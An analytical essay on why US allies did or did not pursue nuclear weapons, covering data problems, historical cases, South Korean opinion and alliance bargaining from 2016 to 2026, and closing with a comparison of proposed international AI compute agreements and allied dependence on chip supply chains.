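Researchers have very few weapons programmes to study. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists thirty-one countries that explored nuclear weapons, of which sixteen launched programmes and ten acquired deliverable weapons. A dataset with one row per country per year can run to thousands of rows, but it contains at most sixteen launches. Researchers have proposed more than sixteen explanations, so several will fit the data about equally well.

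Protected states also differ from unprotected ones in ways that affect their interest in a bomb. Rapp-Hooper (2015) argues in *Absolute Alliances* that a nuclear power gives guarantees only to states that share at least one of its adversaries and have none that the nuclear power does not share. American allies therefore tended to face the Soviet Union, China or North Korea, and had more reason than most countries to want nuclear weapons. A simple comparison of protected and unprotected states could make guarantees look useless even if they worked.

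But selection can also make guarantees look more effective than they are. Israel wanted an American guarantee, did not get one and built a bomb. It counts as an unprotected state with nuclear weapons, but Washington may have withheld the guarantee for reasons that also made Israel likely to seek a bomb, such as enemies that the United States did not share. Statistical models can adjust for the level of threat only if researchers can measure how serious governments thought it was at the time.

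The data also look the same for a government that never wanted a bomb and for one that wanted a bomb but never started a programme because it expected American sanctions. The second government may have left no documents showing its interest. If threats work mainly by discouraging governments from starting programmes, as Miller argues, their successes are nearly invisible. The claim is also hard to disprove, because any state that never started a programme might count as a success.

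Even known programmes are hard to date. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, found that researchers rarely checked whether different dates would change their results. Under one rule, a programme begins in the year the country's highest decision-maker authorised it. By that rule, South Korea's may have begun in December 1974, when Park approved an organised design effort, more than three years after the American division left. If the programme instead began with the physicist's work in 1972, it followed the troop cut much more closely, and the cut looks more like its cause.

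Many datasets also leave out West Germany's disputed programme, as Miller notes. In the 1950s American intelligence analysts repeatedly estimated that West Germany intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Anyone who uses one of these datasets will count those estimates as false alarms, while Gerzhoy would call them correct.

Deciding which states had protection is no easier. The standard data on defence pacts exclude the 1953 treaty between the United States and South Korea because the Korean War never formally ended, so the compilers did not regard the treaty as a true defence pact. Some studies using these data count Latin American states as protected because of 1945 pacts that, as Sukin notes, would not have involved nuclear guarantees. Both choices make guarantees look more effective, because the first removes a protected state that started a programme and the second adds protected states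 that mostly faced little danger.

The following example shows how much one or two such decisions can matter. Suppose that 16 of 100 states started programmes. The split between protected and unprotected states is invented.

| How researchers classify the cases | Protected states with programmes | Unprotected states with programmes |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea unprotected, no West German programme | 3 of 25 (12%) | 13 of 75 (17%) |
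| South Korea protected, no West German programme | 4 of 26 (15%) | 12 of 74 (16%) |
| South Korea protected, West German programme included | 5 of 26 (19%) | 12 of 74 (16%) |

With the first classification, protected states seem less likely to start programmes. Moving South Korea to the protected group removes nearly all the difference, and adding West Germany's programme reverses it. Published studies adjust for wealth, threats and other factors, but their results also depend on a handful of programmes. Monteiro and Debs explain for each country how they coded its threats, relative power and allied protection, which makes their choices easy to challenge.

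### Britain and France

Britain is one of the few allies that had protection and built a bomb anyway. It decided to build one in January 1947, two years before NATO existed, so a failed guarantee cannot explain the decision. The United States had withheld major atomic secrets from Britain during the war, and Congress further restricted the sharing of nuclear information in 1946. Withholding technology did not stop Britain, which relied on its own scientists and tested a weapon in 1952. In 1958, after British hydrogen bomb tests, Washington rewarded Britain by resuming close nuclear cooperation.

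The British hydrogen bomb is also an example of Sukin's mechanism. In 1954 Britain refused to join an American intervention in Indochina, largely because ministers feared that it would provoke China and lead to a world war. Lord Salisbury, a senior minister, argued that without the hydrogen bomb Britain could not stop impatient Americans from starting such a war. The British government thus wanted the weapon partly to restrain its protector. But the bomb gave Britain less independence than it might seem. Lanoszka notes that Britain, unlike France, cannot maintain its arsenal without American technical support.

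France tested its first bomb in February 1960, after more than a decade of NATO membership. Washington had refused it the nuclear help it gave Britain, but did not threaten to stop defending France unless it gave up the programme. Such a threat would have been hard to believe, because American troops in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army, and Washington could not have withdrawn that protection without also abandoning the West Germans. In the earlier formula, r1 and r2 were almost equal for France. De Gaulle relied on this when he withdrew France from NATO's military command in 1966 but kept it in the alliance.

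### Japan, Australia and Norway

Japan, Australia and Norway considered nuclear weapons but did not acquire them. Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), writes that Japan and Australia began to move towards an arsenal after China's 1964 test and that American efforts were important in preventing them from going further. Lanoszka warns against attributing too much to the United States, which had serious difficulty restraining Japan.

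In December 1964 Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told the American ambassador that it was only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons if others had them. President Johnson assured Sato the following month that the United States would defend Japan. A secret Japanese study in the late 1960s concluded that a bomb would isolate the country and do little for its security. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. In 1977 President Carter objected to a new Japanese reprocessing plant, then agreed to let it operate under limits. Japan can still enrich uranium and reprocess fuel, and Kim and Jeong cite an estimate that it could build a bomb within a few months to two years. The United States mostly reassured Japan and pressured it less than it pressured South Korea. Japan did not build a bomb, but it ended up with a much stronger capacity to build one.

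Australia's leaders had asked Britain about obtaining nuclear weapons in the 1950s, before China's test. Interest revived in the late 1960s under Prime Minister John Gorton, who distrusted the NPT and supported a power reactor at Jervis Bay that could also have produced plutonium. American officials went to Canberra in 1968 to explain the treaty and argue for it, but they did not threaten to end the alliance. Gorton's government signed in 1970, his successor shelved the reactor, and a new Labor government ratified the treaty in 1973. American persuasion may have helped with the signature, but two changes of prime minister appear to have mattered at least as much.

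Norway made heavy water and opened a research reactor with the Netherlands in 1951. A few of its scientists and defence officials were interested in a weapons option, but their interest never became an organised programme. Norway did not allow foreign troops to be based there in peacetime, and in 1957 its government also declined to host nuclear weapons. This fits Reiter's argument that threatened states may refuse commitments that seem likely to draw them into a war. It fits Lanoszka's emphasis on stationed troops less well, because Norway gave up the idea of a bomb without them. Norway had no weapons programme for Washington to threaten, so its restraint is not evidence that threats work.

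### Counting attempts as well as successes

A list of programmes that ended after American pressure will always make pressure look effective, because it excludes any that continued. The United States also chose which allies to pressure. Lanoszka argues that South Korea was an easy target because its programme was still at an early stage when Washington wanted to show it was serious about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. France was a much harder target, and Washington never made it choose between nuclear weapons and the American guarantee. Success with weak allies whose programmes were unfinished is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the guarantor threatened a strong one.

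Studying only the states on which Washington imposed sanctions leads to the opposite mistake, as Miller warns. A fair test of the conditional threat of withdrawal would start with every occasion on which Washington made protection depend on nuclear restraint, and then look at what the ally did. The released records contain few clear examples of such threats against West Germany or South Korea. Taiwan received one in September 1976 and quickly made the promise Washington wanted, but it kept seeking reprocessing technology. Israel, which also faced threats of abandonment according to Debs and Monteiro, built a bomb.

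## Doubts about American protection, 2016–2026

Since 2016, Donald Trump, as a candidate and as president, has repeatedly given allies reason to doubt that the United States would keep protecting them if they did not acquire nuclear weapons. He has also made it less certain that Washington would object if they did.

### Trump's remarks and Yoon's

During the 2016 campaign, Trump said that Japan and South Korea would inevitably acquire nuclear weapons and that this might benefit the United States as well as its allies. He also said he worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, as Chevreuil (2026) notes in *Friendly Proliferation*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research centre. President Eisenhower also saw some merit in allied arsenals, but Trump said so in public while running for office.

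In his first term Trump called on South Korea to pay as much as 400 per cent more towards the cost of the American troops there. A paper by Alexander Hynd and Max Broad in Pacific Forum's *The US and Its Indo-Pacific Allies* (2025) describes what South Koreans feared would follow, including a deal in which Trump would let North Korea keep the missiles that could hit Seoul if it stopped developing those that could hit America. By January 2024 the North had an estimated 50 warheads. Its suspected ability to hit American cities also raised the question of whether a president would "trade San Francisco for Seoul", a version of the question Sputnik had raised in Europe.

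On 11 January 2023, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol said that if the North Korean threat grew worse, his country might bring in tactical nuclear weapons "or build them on our own". South Korean conservatives had been campaigning for a bomb for a decade, but Yoon raised the idea as president.

Yoon may have been bargaining. An American indictment of an alleged unregistered agent for South Korea quotes a conversation recorded the day before Yoon's remark. In it, a South Korean official told the accused that Seoul wanted a "nuclear consultation group" and a part in decisions. Hynd and Broad think this suggests that the remark was a successful attempt to win concessions. Yoon's national security adviser later said that the Americans had proposed a separate written document. Both accounts could be true, since Seoul could have sought consultation while Washington sought a written pledge.

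### The Washington Declaration

The two governments announced their bargain on 26 April 2023. In the White House's *Washington Declaration* (2023), President Joe Biden promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea on any possible use of nuclear weapons on the Korean Peninsula. A new Nuclear Consultative Group would discuss nuclear planning, and the two militaries would work out how South Korea's conventional forces could support American nuclear operations. An American submarine armed with nuclear missiles would visit the country. In return, Yoon declared "full confidence" in American extended deterrence and reaffirmed South Korea's obligations under the NPT and its nuclear energy agreement with the United States.

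Yoon's pledge added nothing to South Korea's legal obligations, but it drew political criticism at home, where the conservative newspaper Chosun Ilbo complained that the declaration had tightened the country's "nuclear shackles". The declaration specifies no penalty for breaking the pledge, so in form it offered reassurance without a conditional threat.

The South Korean and American governments soon described the bargain differently. Yoon's deputy national security adviser said that South Koreans would feel they were sharing nuclear weapons with the United States. A White House official publicly denied that this was nuclear sharing, and Biden stressed that he alone had the authority to use the weapons. In 1966 the United States had similarly offered West Germany a seat in a planning group instead of joint control, but West Germany, unlike South Korea, also had American warheads on its soil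 for its own forces to deliver.

Hynd and Broad found that the allies had largely kept their promises on consultation, exercises and visits by American forces, but concluded that the declaration had only a "limited impact" on how South Koreans saw the guarantee. They blamed vague commitments, poor communication and the risk that the arrangement would not last. But Trump endorsed the consultative group in 2025, after he and a new South Korean president had taken office, and Prokerala's *South Korea, US reaffirm goal of North Korea denuclearisation* (2026) reports that it held its sixth meeting in Seoul on 11 June 2026.

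### What South Koreans tell pollsters

The Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul, regularly asks South Koreans whether the United States would use nuclear weapons in response to a North Korean nuclear attack on their country. According to its *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), 59.1 per cent thought so in February 2026, up from 48.9 per cent a year earlier and the highest figure since 2022. When the question mentioned the risk to America, 49.5 per cent thought so, also a record.

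Support for a South Korean bomb also reached a record. It rose from 70.9 per cent in 2024 to 76.2 per cent in 2025, according to the Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2025* (2025), and then to 80 per cent in 2026. Gallup Korea found 65 per cent support in August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). Gallup asked whether the country should possess nuclear weapons independently, while Asan asked whether it should develop them.

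| Poll | Condition mentioned | For a South Korean bomb | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asan, February 2026 | None | 80% | 14.3% |
| Asan, February 2026 | Could lead to international sanctions | 63% | 27.4% |
| Asan, February 2026 | Could lead American troops to leave | 52.2% | 34.9% |
| Asan, February 2026 | Could require nuclear sites and tests in South Korea | 54.1% | 34.9% |
| Gallup Korea, August 2026 | None | 65% | 30% |

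The possible loss of American troops reduced support for a national arsenal more than sanctions did, which suggests that a threat to withdraw would still sway some of the public. But about half of those surveyed would accept even that risk. When the Korea Institute for National Unification asked people to choose in an earlier survey, 44.6 per cent preferred a national arsenal and 40.1 per cent American troops, according to The Korea Daily's *South Koreans prefer own nuclear deterrent over U.S. troops*.

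Measures of confidence also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the same survey, 66.9 per cent had faith in the American commitment, down from 72.1 per cent a year before. But The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning* reports that only 41.2 per cent trusted American nuclear deterrence in a poll that asked whether the umbrella was sufficient against the North. Respondents can believe that the United States would keep its commitment and still doubt that this would be enough to protect them.

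Confidence rose at the same time as support for a bomb, which fits Sukin's experiments better than the view that reassurance alone reduces demand. It also fits Kim and Jeong's idea that South Koreans trust the alliance today but expect it to weaken. In Asan's polls, the share who thought the United States would be stronger than China in ten years fell from 53.2 per cent in 2025 to 46 per cent in 2026. These figures cover the whole population, so they do not show whether the people who expect American decline are the ones who want a bomb.

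Fear of North Korea is not the only reason South Koreans want nuclear weapons. Of the Gallup respondents who did not believe the North could start a war, 58 per cent still wanted South Korea to have them.

The people who would have to carry out such a policy are more cautious. In the survey behind *Breaking Bad*, a study of South Korea's nuclear option, only 34 per cent of the country's foreign-policy thinkers said the government should consider going nuclear; the rest disagreed or were unsure. Supporters preferred a national arsenal to sharing American weapons by two to one, so more consultation would probably not satisfy them.

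### The Gyeongju summit

Yoon lost office after trying to impose martial law in December 2024. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, met Trump in Gyeongju on 29 October 2025, and they agreed on terms that went well beyond consultation. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and promised to work with it on ways to obtain fuel for them. The United States also supported "the process that will lead to" civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

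In 1975 Washington had threatened to withhold reactor loans to keep a small French reprocessing plant out of the country. Now it supported both reprocessing and enrichment in principle, but it had not yet permitted either, because its support was subject to American law and the existing nuclear agreement.

In return, South Korea promised to invest $150 billion in shipbuilding and $200 billion in other strategic sectors, buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030 and raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP. Trump reaffirmed the nuclear guarantee and the "enduring presence" of American forces. The fact sheet does not repeat the NPT pledge that Yoon made in 2023, although the treaty still binds South Korea.

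Ten weeks after the fact sheet appeared, the Pentagon published a new National Defense Strategy, which described South Korea as able to take "primary responsibility" for deterring the North with "critical but more limited U.S. support". According to The Korea Times (2026), the strategy based this judgement on the country's high defence spending, arms industry and conscription. Arab News' *Pentagon foresees ‘more limited’ role in deterring North Korea* points out that the change could lead to cuts in American forces in South Korea.

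This resembles Nixon's approach of 1970 more than Carter's, because the Americans presented their smaller role as a sign of the ally's strength. It did not immediately damage public confidence. Asan's February poll, taken about two weeks after the strategy came out, found confidence in American nuclear retaliation at its peak. Either the public had not noticed the document, or it did not connect conventional military support to the nuclear promise.

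Washington and Seoul have been slow to carry out the Gyeongju agreement. They opened formal talks on 2 June 2026, as Park Ji-won (2026) reported in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*. The two presidents discussed the submarines, enrichment and reprocessing for about half an hour in September, according to Sabah's *Güney Kore ve ABD’den kritik görüşme* (2026). On 6 November South Korea's arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the submarine project in 2027 and deploy the first boat in the late 2030s.

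Seoul still had no fuel for its nuclear submarine project. In *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, Bahk (2026) describes its plan to seek a separate military agreement under the US Atomic Energy Act, as Australia did for its submarines. By then Seoul and Washington had held one vice-ministerial consultation. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and a former South Korean vice defence minister expected them to add constraints because many care about non-proliferation.

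Delays in South Korea's promised investments were also holding back the nuclear talks, according to Ji (2026) in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*. Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* that the allies had postponed their annual defence ministers' meeting. They still consulted on deterrence, and on 4 December The Korea Herald reported in *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026) that another round of talks was planned for the following week.

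### A steadier alliance or a shorter path to a bomb

Supporters of the Gyeongju agreement can argue that it gives a South Korean government something short of a bomb to show voters. When Chevreuil asked 42 American experts about the submarine deal, 14 saw it mainly as a "pressure-release valve" for Seoul's nuclear ambitions. Letting South Korea enrich and reprocess would also remove the old complaint that Washington denies it what it allows Japan. The submarines could also help counter the nuclear forces that North Korea is developing at sea.

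The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* makes the opposing argument that enrichment and reprocessing would let South Korea produce material for a bomb while South Koreans are debating whether to build one. Nine of the experts saw serious proliferation risks in the submarine deal. They doubted that South Korea needed such submarines to defend its coast and feared that the deal would weaken the NPT. Another 11 thought the deal was mostly about reviving American shipyards, and five doubted that it was technically feasible.

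If the United States supplied the submarine fuel, South Korea would depend on the Americans for another important part of its defence, much as it once depended on American reactor loans. An enrichment plant of its own would reduce its dependence, so economic penalties (c in the earlier formula) would hurt Seoul less, and it could finish a bomb sooner. The submarines are therefore easier to justify as a way to steady the alliance than enrichment and reprocessing are.

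Washington can still withhold all three. In June 2026 Eliot Kang, a former assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, warned that talk of nuclear weapons in South Korea could complicate the submarine negotiations (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). A government that hopes for American fuel has a reason to avoid such talk. This leverage will shrink once South Korea has what it wants.

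### Europe and Japan

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The United States' 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) explains that, under the new strategy, Washington expects European allies to take primary responsibility for their conventional defence. As van Hooft notes, the strategy keeps the nuclear guarantee, but with fewer American soldiers in Europe, Washington would have less at stake there.

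Other American actions did more damage. In early 2026 Trump's administration announced that it would acquire Greenland, a territory of its ally Denmark, by any means necessary. It went to war with Iran without notifying its allies, scolded them for not sending their navies to the Persian Gulf and threatened to leave NATO. Threatening to leave for other reasons weakens the threat as a way to keep allies from acquiring nuclear weapons, as it did in the disputes with West Germany over troop costs.

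European governments have mostly looked for another nuclear protector. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a French policy of "forward deterrence", under which France would enlarge its arsenal, link it more closely to conventional precision weapons and hold exercises with several allies. France, Britain and Germany now coordinate on deterrence. Poland has repeatedly asked to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, which would tie it more closely to the United States. Germany, Poland and the Nordic states have had lively public debates about nuclear weapons, but by mid-2026 these had not led to a weapons programme.

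A French guarantee could make Germany or Poland less interested in building their own nuclear weapons. It would also reduce American leverage, because these countries would lose less if the United States withdrew its protection. But it has the same weakness as the American promise, since a French president would have to risk an attack on Paris to defend Warsaw, and would have a much smaller arsenal. France does have more at stake in a European war than the United States, which may make its promise easier to believe.

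Japan's debate also continued into 2026. Van Hooft, who counts Japan and South Korea as latent nuclear powers, says that some of Japan's elite and public favour nuclear weapons. Japan already has enrichment and reprocessing plants, so it would not need the permission that Seoul is seeking.

Van Hooft expects allies in both regions to hedge rather than rush to build bombs, because a rush would be hard to keep secret. Many allies are also buying long-range conventional missiles. These may satisfy some of the demand for a national deterrent, but they would also give a government much of what it needed to deliver a nuclear warhead if it later chose to build one.

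Washington has not relaxed its policy for every state. Five of Chevreuil's interviewees said that it still applied strict limits on nuclear work to states it considered risky, including Taiwan, Ukraine and the Baltic countries. Fortune (2026) observed that the new defence strategy does not mention Taiwan. Taiwan therefore faces firm limits with little reassurance, much as it did in the late 1970s.

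### American experts on letting allies go nuclear

The 42 interviews were part of a study of "friendly proliferation", the idea that Washington could let some allies acquire nuclear weapons, or even help them do so. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, once argued that balancing China must sometimes come before non-proliferation. After taking office, he said the United States would "strenuously oppose" the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly in Europe.

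Between December 2025 and March 2026, Chevreuil put the same 20 questions to people at 25 think tanks, universities and national laboratories. Four people described the outlook on friendly proliferation in their circles as explicitly positive, 15 as trending positive or mixed, and 21 as negative. Two said nobody in their circles discussed it.

The question was about the mood among colleagues, so the answers do not show that 19 of the 42 experts want allies to have the bomb. The middle group also includes people who said only that the idea had become easier to discuss or that it was inevitable. The study calls the 21 negative answers a majority, but they are exactly half. It also states that the sample does not represent the whole American strategic community. Thirty of the 42 specialise in nuclear policy, and they were more hostile to the idea than experts on grand strategy or particular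 regions, so a different mix of people would have given different totals.

A sample like this is more useful for showing which arguments people make and who makes them. Opponents of allies acquiring nuclear weapons fear accidents, the collapse of the NPT and the loss of American control over escalation. Supporters include conservatives who want allies to help deter China and advocates of a smaller American military role abroad. Many interviewees recalled that the idea had become more acceptable over five or ten years, but Chevreuil has no comparable interviews from 2016 to test this.

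Thirty of the experts thought Washington was unlikely to adopt friendly proliferation as official policy. Seven expected that it might quietly tolerate an ally's bomb, four thought the policy could change under certain conditions, such as a crisis over Taiwan, and one simply expected it to change. Quiet tolerance would be hard to arrange because Congress has written sanctions into law against any state, including an ally, that tests a nuclear device or violates safeguards. However, 35 experts believed the government offices that normally review such decisions had weakened or stopped functioning.

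These doubts make bargaining riskier for an ally. Park and Yoon could assume that talk of a bomb would alarm Washington and perhaps win a better guarantee. Some interviewees warned that if an ally tried this now, the United States might be willing to let it build one. The ally could then lose the protection it had been trying to improve.

Chevreuil recommends that Washington strengthen its guarantees and state explicitly that they depend on allies' continued nuclear restraint. Gerzhoy describes a similar combination of threat and promise, though allies would now find the promise harder to believe.

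## What allied states depend on in AI, and what proposals ask of them

Washington was able to press South Korea and Taiwan over reprocessing because both needed American reactors, fuel and loans as well as American protection. Some researchers now propose that governments agree to limit the development of the most capable AI systems. Whether Washington could hold its allies to such an agreement depends partly on what the agreement would require of them, and on what they and the United States need from each other in AI.

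Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model until it performs well. The chips and data centres that do this work are usually called compute. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. The chips are also expensive, few companies can make them, and large numbers are hard to hide. Most proposals therefore try to control compute, much as nuclear safeguards concentrate on uranium and plutonium.

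### The MIRI draft

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. Scher and colleagues expect that nobody could control such a system built with present methods, and that it could kill everyone. They think even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify a halt lasting decades, but they say neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one.

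The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that by 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times the compute the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

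Governments would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which are made by the American company Nvidia and cost about $500,000 for 16 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to move its clusters into facilities open to inspection, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. By the paper's calculations, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training ceiling, while 10,000 would need little more than a day.

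A ceiling on compute would lose its effect if developers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years, 16 H100s could do in a week what now takes them two years. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

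According to the paper, limits on training would not be enough once existing AI systems could do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people used those systems, which is harder to monitor than training. That point was closer in late 2026 than when the paper was written.

A government could leave, as under the NPT, if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice instead of the NPT's three. During that year, it would have to give up or disable its registered chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other states could still act against it after it left if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build a superintelligence.

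### What the draft would mean for allies

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Until the council used its power to add members, the two could amend the treaty for everyone, while other governments could only recommend changes. In 1963 West German leaders resented the prospect of three allied powers running NATO's nuclear affairs without them. Under this draft, American allies would have to accept decisions from a council that included China but not them.

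The terms would most burden the allies that make chips and chip-making machines. The council would have to approve each transfer of AI chip-making equipment unanimously, so China could stop a Dutch company from selling a machine to South Korea. The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. Research on better AI chips, an area in which Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers compete, would be monitored or banned. To leave the agreement later, South Korea would have to surrender or disable equipment that one of its largest industries depends on.

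Taiwan poses a further difficulty because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Taiwan could declare itself bound by the AI agreement without joining it, as it has done with the NPT, and admit inspectors to its chip plants.

### Rewards, sanctions and force

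Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. They also suggest offering benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". Members would normally be free to buy AI chips from one another, but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries over the internet, though members could end this too, along with access to AI models.

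Penalties would begin with trade restrictions, sanctions, limits on assets and visa bans. A member that broke the rules might also have to accept closer monitoring or hand over chips. As a last resort, the draft authorises cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI facilities, against both members and non-members.

None of the fifteen articles makes a defence commitment depend on compliance. The paper offers "security" as a benefit without explaining the term. It could mean protection by a great power or the safety that comes from nobody building a superintelligence, and either meaning would fit the argument equally well.

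One provision would nevertheless affect security guarantees. Members would agree not to treat a necessary and proportionate strike under the treaty as aggression, and not to retaliate for it. If China carried out such a strike on a South Korean data centre, the United States would have promised not to retaliate, despite its defence treaty with South Korea. The draft contains no rule for resolving this conflict.

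### Proposals built on chips, reputation and sabotage

Belfield's proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) relies much more on American allies. He would let the largest training runs continue under regulation instead of halting them. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with the safeguards of a new international agency. He thinks only five governments need to participate actively, those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because their companies control the supply. He expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China.

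Belfield acknowledges that his plan would give governments a reason to smuggle chips or develop their own. It could also draw the complaint often made about the NPT, that it divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent losing access.

Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build the most advanced AI together. If Washington shut the allies out, he writes, they could withhold chips and talent from the American project and start their own. But the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China, and he doubts that they could replace that protection if Washington threatened to withdraw it. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to a conditional threat of withdrawal, but in his example Washington would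 use the threat to stop a rival AI project, not to enforce limits on AI.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO's members and China sign an agreement capping training compute and then press other countries to join. Finke refers to NATO only to identify the signatories and does not discuss using its defence commitment to make them comply. The assumed signatories exclude Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so the largest makers of AI chips and memory would at first be outside the agreement.

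Finke assumes that no signatory could switch off another's data centres, and so expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The agreement would last five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to raise the ceiling. The parties could extend it by two years. A signatory could leave after four months, rather than the twelve in MIRI's proposal. Finke chose the shorter period because the fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months, and members might need to respond quickly if an outsider began to catch up.

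Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a treaty to halt AI would probably fail, because armed forces want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect rival powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let one state dominate the rest. They also propose tracking AI chips as closely as enriched uranium, to keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Their strategy is mainly about rivals, and they do not propose making an ally's protection depend on its restraint in AI.

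### Who depends on whom

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries. Making the most advanced chips requires lithography machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. The market shares in the table are 2025 figures from Scher and colleagues.

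| What AI developers need | Main suppliers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Nvidia, for the vast majority of AI chips | United States |
| Large cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet | United States |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90 per cent | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

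The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the market for nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government looking for another source of the best AI chips would have far less choice than Park Chung-hee had for reprocessing technology, although China is developing its own chips.

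Allies also depend on American models, because none of them has a developer of its own at the frontier in late 2026. When Scher and colleagues estimate the number of top researchers, the leading companies they name are all American or Chinese. Finke treats China as the closest competitor to the United States, about seven months behind. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. France's Mistral is independent but smaller than the American leaders.

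An ally without a frontier developer could still exceed MIRI's ceiling. A training run at the ceiling would take about 280,000 hours on a single H100, so a company or government with a few thousand of these chips could finish it within days. The draft would therefore restrict many allied companies and laboratories beyond the few leading developers.

Losing access to American models or cloud services would affect an ally sooner than losing access to new chips. An American company could cut off a foreign customer's access to either service almost at once. Chips the ally already owned would keep working, but Belfield points out that they are hard to stockpile usefully, since new generations make them outdated within a few years or even months.

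The United States depends on its allies just as heavily for manufacturing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the West's supply of new AI chips and hurt the West more than China, which spends heavily on its own plants. They want Western governments to subsidise domestic chip factories. The United States has begun to do so, but Belfield reports that TSMC plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. Until American factories can replace that production, the United States has a reason to defend Taiwan that it did not have when it ended their defence treaty.

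Belfield also thinks these resources give allies some leverage over Washington. But if the Netherlands or Taiwan withheld machines or chips, its own companies would lose sales, and the move would disrupt production of the Nvidia chips its own AI developers need.

### Chip controls and the ranking of allies

The United States has already asked allies to give up sales for the sake of its AI policy. From 2018, American officials urged the Dutch government not to let ASML ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and the government withheld the export licence. In October 2022, the United States restricted its own exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Chinese companies could have bought some of the same equipment from Dutch or Japanese firms, so American officials asked both governments for matching controls.

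The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chip-making equipment exports in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them in September for the more advanced models of an older type of ASML machine. The United States also claimed authority over some foreign-made equipment that relied on American technology. When the Commerce Department extended this claim in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan.

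Belfield attributes the allies' cooperation to shared concern about China and to "the alliance politics of partnering with the USA", which could mean anything from goodwill to fear of losing protection. The exemption suggests a more ordinary motive, because governments that adopted their own controls kept the power to license their own companies' exports.

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department went further and ranked countries by how freely they could buy AI chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, in the top group, which could buy chips with few restrictions. The bottom group, made up of China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, could buy almost none.

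Most other countries faced a default limit of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. A government could double its limit by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. Conditional offers like this might support an AI agreement, though this one was for chips rather than protection.

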